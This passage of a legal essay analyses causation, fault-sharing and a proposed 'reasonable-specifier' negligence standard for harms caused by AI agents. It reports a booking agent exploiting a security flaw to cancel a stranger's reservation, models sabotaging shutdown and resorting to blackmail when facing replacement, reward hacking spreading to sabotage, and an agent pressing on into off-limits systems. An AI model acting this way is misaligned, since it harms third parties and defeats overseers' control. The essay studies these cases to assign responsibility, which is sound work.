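Suppose that any one of three precautions would have stopped the gym agent from cancelling a stranger's place: a penalty in training for exploiting security flaws, a confirmation step, or a line in the request about other people's bookings. Nobody took any of them. Each omission meets the but-for test of factual cause, so no defendant can avoid liability by pointing out that the others could also have prevented the harm.

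The test works badly when one precaution would have been useless without another. In *Saunders System v. Adams* (1928), a hire car with defective brakes injured someone. Alabama's highest court held that the hire company was not liable if the driver had never tried to brake. The driver could have replied that braking wouldn't have worked, and if both arguments succeed, the victim gets nothing. Similarly, a deployer that left out a confirmation step could argue that its user approved everything without reading it.

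Courts solved a similar problem in fire cases. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, whoever carelessly started one of them is liable. Scholars disagree about how well that rule fits omissions.

Uncertainty can also defeat a good claim. Suppose each of the three precautions had only a 40 percent chance of preventing the harm, independently of the others. The claimant has to show that a particular defendant's precaution would more likely than not have worked, and can't do so for any of them. Yet the chance that at least one would have worked is

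1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

Some American courts compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery, but they have mostly confined this to medical cases.

### Acts that come in between

A developer may argue that a later act, such as the user's request, was the real cause. A later act usually frees an earlier defendant from liability only if it causes a harm outside the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. People buy booking agents to get into full classes, so a user's request to move up a queue would not free the developer from liability, though unusual misuse might. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that product liability generally does not make manufacturers pay for misuse or later modification that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

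Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes a bolder argument, that the AI's unexpected action broke the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the victim. If courts accepted this, the developer, deployer and user could all use it, because the agent's choice always comes after their instructions. The victim would be left with a claim against the software, which has no assets to pay damages.

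### California's AB 316

California ruled that argument out when Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to its Civil Code. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the text.

The first part defines AI as a system that works out from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". It therefore covers an AI system even if nobody fully wrote down its goal. The second part bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The third part preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

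Legislators clarified what defendants could still argue only late in the process. Two business groups had objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025)). The Senate amended it on 2 September 2025 (California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025)). The Assembly accepted the changes 78–0, and the bill became law on 13 October (LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025)), taking effect on 1 January 2026.

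The statute's immediate effect is probably modest. It removes a defense but doesn't create a right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, and one of the bill's own supporters told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that it would not make cases easier to prove. Legislative staff knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an AI's autonomy. Their example of one who tried was Air Canada, which had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity".

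If the displaced gym customer sued in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that careful testing would not have revealed the behaviour, that the user would have approved the cancellation, or that the gym's software supplier was mainly at fault. The argument about testing comes close to the barred defence, because unpredictability is much of what people mean by autonomy. A sensible way to separate the two would be to ask whether the developer offers evidence of its own care, such as test results, which bear on foreseeability. A developer that only describes how independent the agent was is using the barred defence.

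### Percentages of fault

Jurors usually assign each careless party a percentage of the fault. Under comparative fault, a claimant's damages fall by the claimant's own share, which for a stranger on a waitlist would normally be zero. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect everything from any one defendant, who can then seek contributions from the others. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses and several liability for losses such as distress. The European Union's product liability directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

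Jurors may want to assign a share of fault to the AI, even though it cannot legally bear one. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical cases and divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36 percent blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told the participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

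In 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned blame to the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Much of this happened because participants raised everyone's share in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could check, users or victims gained more than a proportional increase would explain. One participant, who had given the AI 15 percent, raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 percent and the user's from 35 to 45 after the AI was removed, and cut the deployer's from 40 to 30.

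These results are suggestive, though the participants read short descriptions and never deliberated. In two of the four cases, the researchers gave the deployer no part in causing the harm, so blaming the user may have been right. Still, AB 316 puts Californian jurors in much the same position as the participants. They will hear about a machine's surprising act but cannot assign fault to the machine. Judges could help by telling jurors to treat the act as evidence about the people who built, configured and used the machine.

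Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that victims do not lose money when jurors blame a user who cannot pay. One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault to reach a rich company. The experiment found limited evidence of this. After participants learned of a rule with a threshold that affected compensation, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, although answers shifted slightly in victims' favour on average. A stronger objection is that the proposal includes users, so an individual with 10 percent of the fault could have to pay all the damages and then pursue a bankrupt company for the rest. The European rule avoids this by applying to businesses.

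### Contracts that shift the loss

The defendant that pays the victim may not bear the final cost, because another company may have promised to cover its liability in an indemnity clause. A developer can use such a clause to make its customers pay for claims about its model. Courts may scrutinise these clauses when the company disclaiming responsibility designed or controlled the agent, according to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

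Gabison and Xian point out that AI providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their systems, which is a reasonable argument for indemnities. But an indemnity can leave the developer with little reason to fix a reward that only the developer can change.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* restricts indemnities for discrimination in important decisions that automated systems materially influence. Courts will divide fault for such discrimination between developers and deployers, and clauses that indemnify either company for its own discriminatory acts or omissions will generally be void. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. That gives developers a reason to say precisely what a system is for, but also to describe its intended uses narrowly. Davis Wright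 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

### Developers, deployers or users

Developers know best how an agent tends to behave and have the most control over it. They choose the reward and can retrain the model. Gabison and Xian apply the economic principle that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Users often can't tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, and may be unable to fix one they find. Lior told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

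Deployers know the setting in which an agent will work and decide what it can access. A company that connects an agent to a hospital's waiting list, for example, knows that a cancelled place could mean a missed operation, while the developer may know only that its model edits lists. However, some deployers are small firms using a model they cannot inspect. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that such businesses may not have the power, access or capability to address every risk.

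One reason to hold users liable is that they choose the task and benefit from it. If someone uses ChatGPT to draft a contract and the contract contains errors, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* expects courts to treat the software like a word processor and hold the user liable. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own steps, because a user can feel in control of a process they do not understand. The case for holding users liable is strongest when they knew something nobody else did. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge the developer by the agent's characteristics at deployment, and the user by what they did with an agent of that kind.

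These arguments are harder to apply when nobody can explain why the model produced a particular output. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, argue that courts need not begin with the output. They draw on system safety, an engineering approach to accidents, and treat an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, such as what the system makes possible, where people use it and how the organisations around it work. Examining these conditions makes it easier to decide what each participant in the supply chain could have foreseen and what care each could have taken.

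In the gym case, the agent could send commands to a live booking system, the system accepted cancellations from the wrong person, the user wanted to get ahead of other people, and nobody had to approve the cancellation. Someone could have changed each of these conditions without knowing why the model chose the first person on the list. Examining these conditions is a better starting point than searching for a single bad calculation, but with hindsight almost any condition looks like one that somebody should have changed. The Hand formula could help a jury decide which omissions were careless, but the jury would still have to judge how serious each one was.

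### Dividing the fitness-class loss

The real user, Andrew, ran the agent himself. To separate the roles, suppose instead that a company configured and hosted it for him. Suppose also that California law applied, the displaced customer suffered a recognised economic loss of $1,000, and a jury found everyone careless. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Party | Original facts | Deployer removed a confirmation step | User wrote "whatever it takes" |
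|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 35% | 15% | 30% |
| Deployer | 30% | 55% | 25% |
| Booking-software supplier | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| User | 10% | 10% | 25% |

On the original facts, the developer gets the largest share of the liability because its model exploited a flaw without requesting approval. The deployer also gets a share because it gave the agent access to the booking system without an adequate limit, as does the supplier because it failed to check who was cancelling a reservation. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate advised online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It also advised individuals to review an agent's actions that may affect other people, which is a reason to give the user a small share.

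If the deployer could not pay its $300, the customer could collect the full $1,000 from any of the others. Courts often divide an unpaid share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The developer would then bear $500, the supplier about $357 and the user about $143.

In the second version, the developer supplied a confirmation step and the deployer switched it off to make bookings faster. Most of the developer's share of the liability moves to the deployer, which knowingly removed a protection for strangers. The developer keeps some because the model still tried to exploit the flaw, and it should keep more if it let the deployer switch off the step without explaining the danger.

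Telling the agent to do "whatever it takes" adds less to the user's fault than it might seem. Someone who says this to a human assistant is asking for effort, not authorising them to break into a computer. People say it often, so developers and deployers should expect it. But the user had already seen this agent get round the gym's limit on advance bookings, so telling it to try harder without adding any restriction was careless.

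Combining the two changes lets the deployer argue that a user who wrote "whatever it takes" would have approved the cancellation anyway, so removing the step made no difference. This is the *Saunders* problem again. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened, partly because there was no lifeguard, so the court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A deployer that removes a confirmation step also removes the record of what the user would have answered, so there is a good case for treating it the same way.

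### What prompts, logs and test records would prove

| Record | What it could prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and test results | What behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether it had seen the agent exploit flaws | Developer |
| System prompt and its earlier versions | Which limits the deployer wrote or removed, and when | Deployer |
| User's messages | What the user asked for and knew | User and deployer |
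| Log of the agent's actions | Which commands it sent, and whether anyone approved them | Deployer, or a user who runs the agent |
| Booking system's records | Whose place the agent cancelled, and through which account | Gym or its software supplier |

The stranger has none of these records and may know only that a place has disappeared. The gym's records could lead to Andrew's account, and his messages could then lead to the deployer and developer. American litigants can demand relevant documents from their opponents and subpoena other people for theirs, though a judge may restrict access to trade secrets. Someone who lost a place in a gym class is unlikely to pay a lawyer to do all this.

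The order of events matters as much as the words. The agent told Andrew that it had already tested the flaw on the first person in the queue, which is good evidence that he had not approved that cancellation in advance. Yao would make such logs the main evidence for sorting cases, but a log of one booking cannot show what the developer had learned while training the agent, so a claimant needs the test records for that.

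Complete records could also help prove causation. Suppose an expert repeats the task 100 times with the original prompt, and the agent cancels a stranger's place in 60 of them. With a written limit, it does so in 3. If the limit never causes a cancellation that would not otherwise have happened, the chance that it would have prevented the actual one is

(60 − 3) ÷ 60 = 95 percent

That comfortably meets the civil standard of proof. But the expert would need the same model and a realistic copy of the booking system, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of trial.

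Companies may also delete logs routinely. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company should expect a lawsuit. Under federal rules, a judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. An early request to preserve records is therefore valuable. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have sent OpenAI such a request about the Hugging Face intrusion. An injured customer who doesn't know which company was involved cannot send one.

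One remedy is to make the companies explain what they did. Mozilla (2025) proposed that parties along the AI supply chain share liability according to fault, and that claimants get better access to evidence and an easier burden of proof. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help a claimant show that someone was careless, but not whether it was the developer or the deployer.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a California case, offers a way to deal with that. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The state's supreme court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been responsible for him, and left them to explain what had happened. Later courts have applied the case cautiously, partly because those defendants shared the care of an unconscious patient. A developer and a deployer that together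 supply an agent and control its records are in a fairly similar position, but a user who typed one sentence is not, and can hand over the conversation.

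## Whether a reasonable-specifier standard would work

Before jurors divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user, they have to decide what each of them should have done. Negligence law requires reasonable care but contains almost no guidance on what that means for someone writing an objective. A reasonable-specifier standard would provide that guidance.

### The standard and its relatives

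Someone who wrote an objective for an AI system would be liable for an injury the system caused if:

- the injury was of a kind that a reasonable person in the same role would have guarded against when writing, testing or revising the objective;
- the writer omitted a precaution that such a person would have taken, given its cost and the writer's control over the system; and
- that precaution would probably have prevented the injury.

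Each part of the standard comes from ordinary negligence law, and only the application to objectives is new. The usual restrictions on claims for financial loss would still apply, so it would not by itself help the stranger on the gym waitlist.

Because nobody can write a complete objective, a missing limit alone can't prove carelessness. A court would have to look at the author's process, including whom they considered, what they tested and how they responded to early signs of trouble. But a thorough process would not be a complete defence, since a company could hold ten meetings about a system prompt and still omit a limit that anyone should have seen was necessary. Conversely, someone who wrote an instruction in ten seconds would not be liable if an hour's thought would have produced the same words.

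No court or legislature has adopted a reasonable-specifier standard, and nobody appears to have proposed one under that name. Several proposals with similar names apply to something other than the person who writes the objective. Abbott's reasonable computer standard tests what the machine did, and Yao's Reasonable Agent standard concerns the safety features that developers build. A paper called "The Reasonable Coder" has a closer title, since it names the person who writes the instructions. Choi commented on that paper at a 2019 conference, according to the *Curriculum Vitae for Bryan H. Choi*.

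In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) would call an algorithm negligent if it injured people more often than the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose that human and AI booking assistants together harm a stranger once in every 10,000 tasks. The hypothetical booking company's agent, at 1 in 20,000, would pass even though the company had left out a written limit whose benefit far outweighed the burden of adding it. A careful deployer with only a poor model available might fail. An injury rate is a sensible way to decide whether a system should be in use at all, but it doesn't help someone writing a prompt decide what to include.

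The ideas closest in substance to a reasonable-specifier standard are Ramakrishnan's suggestion that courts consider intentions a developer was negligent not to have, and Ayres and Balkin's expectation that users will take care with their prompts. A workable standard would need to be more specific than either.

### What a careful author would do

Six duties seem to cover most of the precautions that mattered in the incidents and cases so far. What they require varies greatly with the author's role.

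| Duty | Lay user | Business deployer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider other people | Think about anyone the request obviously affects | List the groups the agent will affect, and ask staff who deal with them | Consider outsiders the model could reach, including during training and testing |
| State hard limits | Mention dangers they know about | Write a limit for each serious harm they can identify | Put limits into the reward as well as the instructions |
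| Test for gaming | Usually nothing | Try the prompt on realistic tasks, including some that can't be done properly | Look for exploits throughout training, and let outsiders look too |
| Limit permissions | Refuse access that the task plainly doesn't need | Give the agent only the accounts and powers it needs | Isolate test environments, and give customers narrow default permissions |
| Require confirmation | Read a request before approving it | Require approval for acts that are irreversible or affect third parties | Build confirmation steps that customers can't switch off by accident |
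| Monitor and correct | Stop an agent that they see misbehaving | Review logs, and pause the agent after a serious incident | Monitor use, fix the reward and warn customers |

A lay user's duties depend mostly on what they have seen, while the developer has far more duties because it can study and change the model. Rane would have courts consider whether a human could override an unreasonable decision, which is a good way to judge how much whoever writes the objective should specify in advance.

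A person's role should depend on what they do, not on whether they are paid. Choi points out that the standard of reasonable care is the same for an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models as for a paid expert, just as newly licensed teenagers must drive as carefully as everyone else. Someone who puts an agent online for thousands of strangers would therefore be a deployer, even if the project began as a weekend experiment. Within a company, an engineer who designs the reward would face different expectations from a junior employee who cleans the data.

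Jurors should not treat the table as a checklist, because the duties overlap and doing one well can make another unnecessary. For example, a booking agent that cannot cancel reservations doesn't need an instruction not to cancel them. Limiting permissions is probably the most dependable of the six duties because it works even if the model misinterprets or fails to follow its instructions. But limits that prevent harm often also reduce the useful work an agent can do.

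### Professional custom or a jury's judgement

Jurors in an ordinary negligence case decide whether the defendant's way of working was reasonable, but in a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer they generally decide only whether the defendant departed from an accepted custom of the profession. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing Choi's work on this question for Jotwell, describes the choice as one between a standard set by the jury and one set by the profession.

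Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that the customary standard suits an occupation when some bad outcomes are unavoidable, society depends on the service, and practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain. The standard is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care. It protects people who follow a respectable minority approach, but it usually requires expert testimony about the customs. Professionals can't disclaim malpractice liability by contract, which would matter to businesses that buy a model on the developer's terms.

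Designing a training reward plausibly meets two of these conditions. Choi reports that developers make many technical choices by trial and error, without a theory of why they work, and lists a misaligned "objective function" among the sources of harm that can remain even when the work is competent. In 2024, Choi doubted that AI was essential and compared it with early aviation, which the American Law Institute classed as ultrahazardous in 1938. Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Courts could later move to customary care where experts still disagreed, and to ordinary reasonable care where they had reached a consensus.

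Many more people and businesses rely on AI now than when Choi wrote, so the case for treating it like a 1930s aeroplane has weakened. Later in 2024, Choi also viewed customary care more favourably, and observed that strict liability can't elicit useful safety information if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

System prompts are different because the people who write them, such as shop managers and letting agents, have no common training and no body of experts to consult. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that courts have consistently refused to treat even software developers as professionals in the legal sense. A jury can understand a prompt by reading it, so there is little reason to defer to professional custom. The case for deference is stronger for training rewards, but deference should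 not extend to practices that developers already know to be dangerous.

### When there is no custom

Defendants may object that the field is too young to have settled practices, so no author can know what is expected. Learned Hand dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. Neither crew had heard the evening forecast of strong winds because the only radios on board belonged to the tugs' masters and weren't working. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a morning forecast that was milder than the evening one.

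Lawyers quote the case for Hand's remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. But Hand found that no custom existed, so he didn't have to condemn one. One company supplied radios to its tugs, and the others left that to their crews. Hand held that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

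That reasoning suits a young industry. If some deployers already require approval before an agent deletes a customer's records, others can't defend themselves by saying the practice isn't universal. Hand required a receiver, rather than every available device, because a good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling a half-mile string of barges could do little once a storm had begun. Similarly, an agent with broad permissions may finish the damage before anyone can intervene.

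The case is still influential. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an online index of case law, lists citations from 89 courts, including one in a 2023 decision about Caterpillar. It also lists *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), in which a federal appeals court cautioned against finding that an entire trade had lagged without good reason. A claimant should therefore have to show that the missing precaution was available and worth having, not merely that one unusually cautious company used it.

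Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to piece together a benchmark for AI from several sources, since there is no single federal standard. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary frameworks already have legal force because courts can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But Choi notes that this framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement, so a jury could rarely use it to decide whether a particular limit belonged in a prompt.

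Choi suggests compiling lists of unacceptable practices, as some organisations have done for cybersecurity. That would be a better start. People who disagree about the ideal system prompt might still agree that nobody should let an agent delete data that has no backup, or keep training a model with a grader it has learned to exploit. Anyone following such a list would know what to avoid, and a jury could use it without choosing between competing engineering approaches.

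### Knight Capital and "reasonably designed" controls

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced a comparable standard against a company whose automated system went wrong. Its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to stock markets to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

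The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one broker fell short. Knight used a program to divide each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to market. An old function kept sending smaller orders until the original was filled. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, so the function would no longer stop once an order was filled, and didn't retest it.

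In July 2012 a technician installing new code on Knight's eight servers missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The missing limit was "stop when the customer's order is complete". Knight had once included it and later broke it by accident, so its mistake was in revising and checking its instructions. A standard that applied only to the original wording would not have covered that mistake.

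The SEC didn't treat the loss as sufficient proof of a violation. It identified particular controls that Knight should have had:

- A second technician did not check the installation, though the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.
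- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.
- Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made it worse.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A developer would make the same error if it patched each exploit its model found without asking why the model kept finding them.

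In the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's reading of "reasonably designed". The SEC had expert investigators and a rule that listed the main controls, and a jury in an AI case would have neither. The case is therefore good evidence that investigators can judge the process behind an automated system by looking for specific missing controls, but weaker evidence that jurors could do so unaided.

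The penalty was only about 2.6 percent of what Knight had lost. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident and still failed. A company whose agent mostly harms other people has much less financial reason to be careful, so liability would have to provide more of the incentive.

### Two prompts for one heating bill

Suppose an energy-management firm in New York City uses an AI agent to control the thermostats in an apartment building. In January, an employee gives it this task:

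> Cut the heating bill by 20 percent this month.

A more careful employee might have written:

> Try to cut the heating bill by 20 percent this month. Keep every apartment at 68°F or above, day and night. Ask me before turning the heat off anywhere. If you can't save 20 percent within these limits, stop and tell me.

The agent lets the apartments fall to 50°F overnight, and an 84-year-old tenant goes to hospital with hypothermia. Because she suffered bodily harm, the firm would have trouble denying that it owed her a duty of care.

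If the employee wrote the short prompt, a jury would very probably find the firm careless. A building's heating most obviously affects its tenants, and the limit takes one sentence to write. City law requires landlords, not the firm, to keep apartments at 62°F or above on winter nights, but anyone who manages heating for a living should know about that duty.

| Other versions of the facts | What a jury could decide |
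|---|---|
| The employee wrote the longer prompt, and the firm had tested the agent and set a temperature alarm. The agent ignored the limit and disabled the alarm. | The firm took reasonable care. The tenant would have a better claim against the developer. |
| The employee wrote the longer prompt, but nobody tested the agent or set a minimum on the thermostats. The agent ignored the limit. | The firm was careless, because the thermostats could have enforced the limit without relying on the agent. |
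| The employee wrote the short prompt, but the apartment was cold because the boiler broke down. | The prompt was careless but didn't cause the injury. |
| The employee wrote forty rules about privacy and politeness, but no minimum temperature. | The firm was careless. Length doesn't make up for missing the obvious danger. |

The longer prompt's final sentence matters because it tells the agent that it may stop. A 20 percent saving may be impossible without making someone cold, and an agent with a fixed target and no permission to fail has reason to look for an unacceptable way to reach it, as OpenAI's agents did when they met tasks that no model had solved. Adding this permission takes little effort, and an author can do it without predicting how the agent would otherwise go wrong.

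A jury should be more lenient with a tenant who types the short prompt into a thermostat app to lower her own bill. She may not have known that her pipes could freeze and flood the apartment below. The company that sold the app should have known, and could have set a minimum temperature for every customer.

### Hindsight

After an elderly woman has nearly frozen, it is obvious that the prompt needed a minimum temperature. Jurors may find every omission just as obvious once it has caused harm. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should hire a bridge operator to guard against a flood. Only 24 percent of those deciding beforehand said yes, but 57 percent of those who knew that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not hiring one. Warning people about hindsight made almost no difference.

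Hindsight affects all negligence cases, but judgments about objectives are especially vulnerable to it. After the event, critics can always suggest another sentence that the objective could have included, and each addition seems to require little extra work. The full burden becomes clear only when one counts all the other sentences that would have seemed equally sensible beforehand.

Judging the author's process helps because it focuses on what the author knew and did at the time. Writing a prompt is also easier to repeat than designing a bridge, so an expert could ask 40 energy managers who knew nothing about the accident to write instructions for the same agent. If 35 of them included a minimum temperature, the omission was careless. If only two did, the jury should hesitate to find carelessness, though under *The T.J. Hooper* a common omission can still be negligent. People in a study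 may take more care than they would on a busy morning, but the exercise would still be better than asking jurors to ignore what they know about the accident.

### Whether fuller instructions change behaviour

The standard would be pointless if careful wording had no effect on what AI systems do. Experiments with 2025 models show that a clear instruction can help a great deal but does not work reliably.

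Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. Without further instruction, the model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100. By the same calculation as for the gym agent, the instruction would have had about a 91 percent chance of preventing an injury caused by such sabotage, so a claimant could easily prove that omitting it mattered. But an author who included it would still have faced about a 1 in 14 chance of sabotage. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the same group found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a deployer would normally put it.

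Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found a similar result in a harsher test. In simulated companies, models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. Explicit rules against using personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but came nowhere near preventing it.

Adding rules can bring diminishing returns. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each requiring the report to include a particular word. At 500 instructions, even the best model followed only 68 percent, and models tended to favour the earlier ones. Including a word differs from obeying a safety limit, and newer models may manage longer lists. Still, a company that buries its one vital limit under hundreds of minor rules takes an easily avoidable risk.

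A developer's prohibition can do harm if the training reward contradicts it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A developer that forbids cheating while rewarding it may be teaching the model to disregard instructions, so the careful response is to fix the reward.

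These results support the objection that good wording can't stop a model from ignoring its instructions. Rewording the task would not reliably have stopped the OpenAI agent that recognised Hugging Face as off limits and carried on. The objection rules out a standard concerned only with wording, but the duties to limit permissions, test and monitor exist largely because instructions fail. An author who took those precautions should not be liable if the model gets around them, and the injured party's claim should be against the developer.

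### Better models and shorter prompts

Another objection is that the standard would go out of date. As models get better at inferring what people mean, prompt writers should need to write less, and a court that expected detailed prompts would be rewarding a skill that was becoming obsolete.

A specifier who gives a task to an AI agent that reliably respects unstated limits is not careless for leaving them unstated. The reasonable-specifier standard allows for this because it takes into account the system being used. But the specifier would need some basis for trusting the agent, such as test results or the developer's published assurances. If those assurances were wrong, much of the blame would shift to the developer. A more capable model can also find harmful ways to complete a task that a weaker one would have missed, so a model that understands people better is not necessarily safer to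 leave unsupervised.

Better models also make it easier to take reasonable care. Before giving the agent control of anything, an employee at the energy firm could have asked it who might be hurt by a 20 percent cut in heating. A competent model would almost certainly have mentioned elderly tenants. When a useful check takes one minute and no expertise, the burden in the Hand formula is smaller, and it is harder to excuse an author who never thought about other people.

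### Prompts written for a courtroom

If juries look at process, companies will produce evidence of it. Lawyers are already encouraging this. Hogan Lovells describes traceability as a strategic asset in litigation, because version histories, audit trails and records of human review can influence whether a dispute over causation ends early. Some of the resulting paperwork would also be useful to claimants, but some would exist only to impress a jury.

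As a warning, Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The researchers found that formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues would have companies document how they engaged with new risks and why they accepted particular trade-offs, not just that they followed a procedure.

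Knight's compliance staff also compiled a list of existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Its chief executive then signed a certificate stating that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that the controls were reasonably designed. Jurors could similarly check an AI company's records for evidence that a review changed something. A dated test that found a problem, followed by a new limit and a second test, is much more persuasive than a long risk assessment that left the prompt unchanged.

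In a response to Choi's work, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) doubts that a new standard of care would be enough to reform AI development, and argues that reform would also require self-governing professional institutions and a change in the field's culture. That is plausible for the few companies that train frontier models, where engineers could refuse to sign off on a reward they considered unsafe. But no profession is likely to govern everyone who writes a system prompt. For those authors, a standard of care may have to be applied through more ordinary means, such as an insurer's questionnaire or a software template that requires a minimum temperature before the agent can control the heating.
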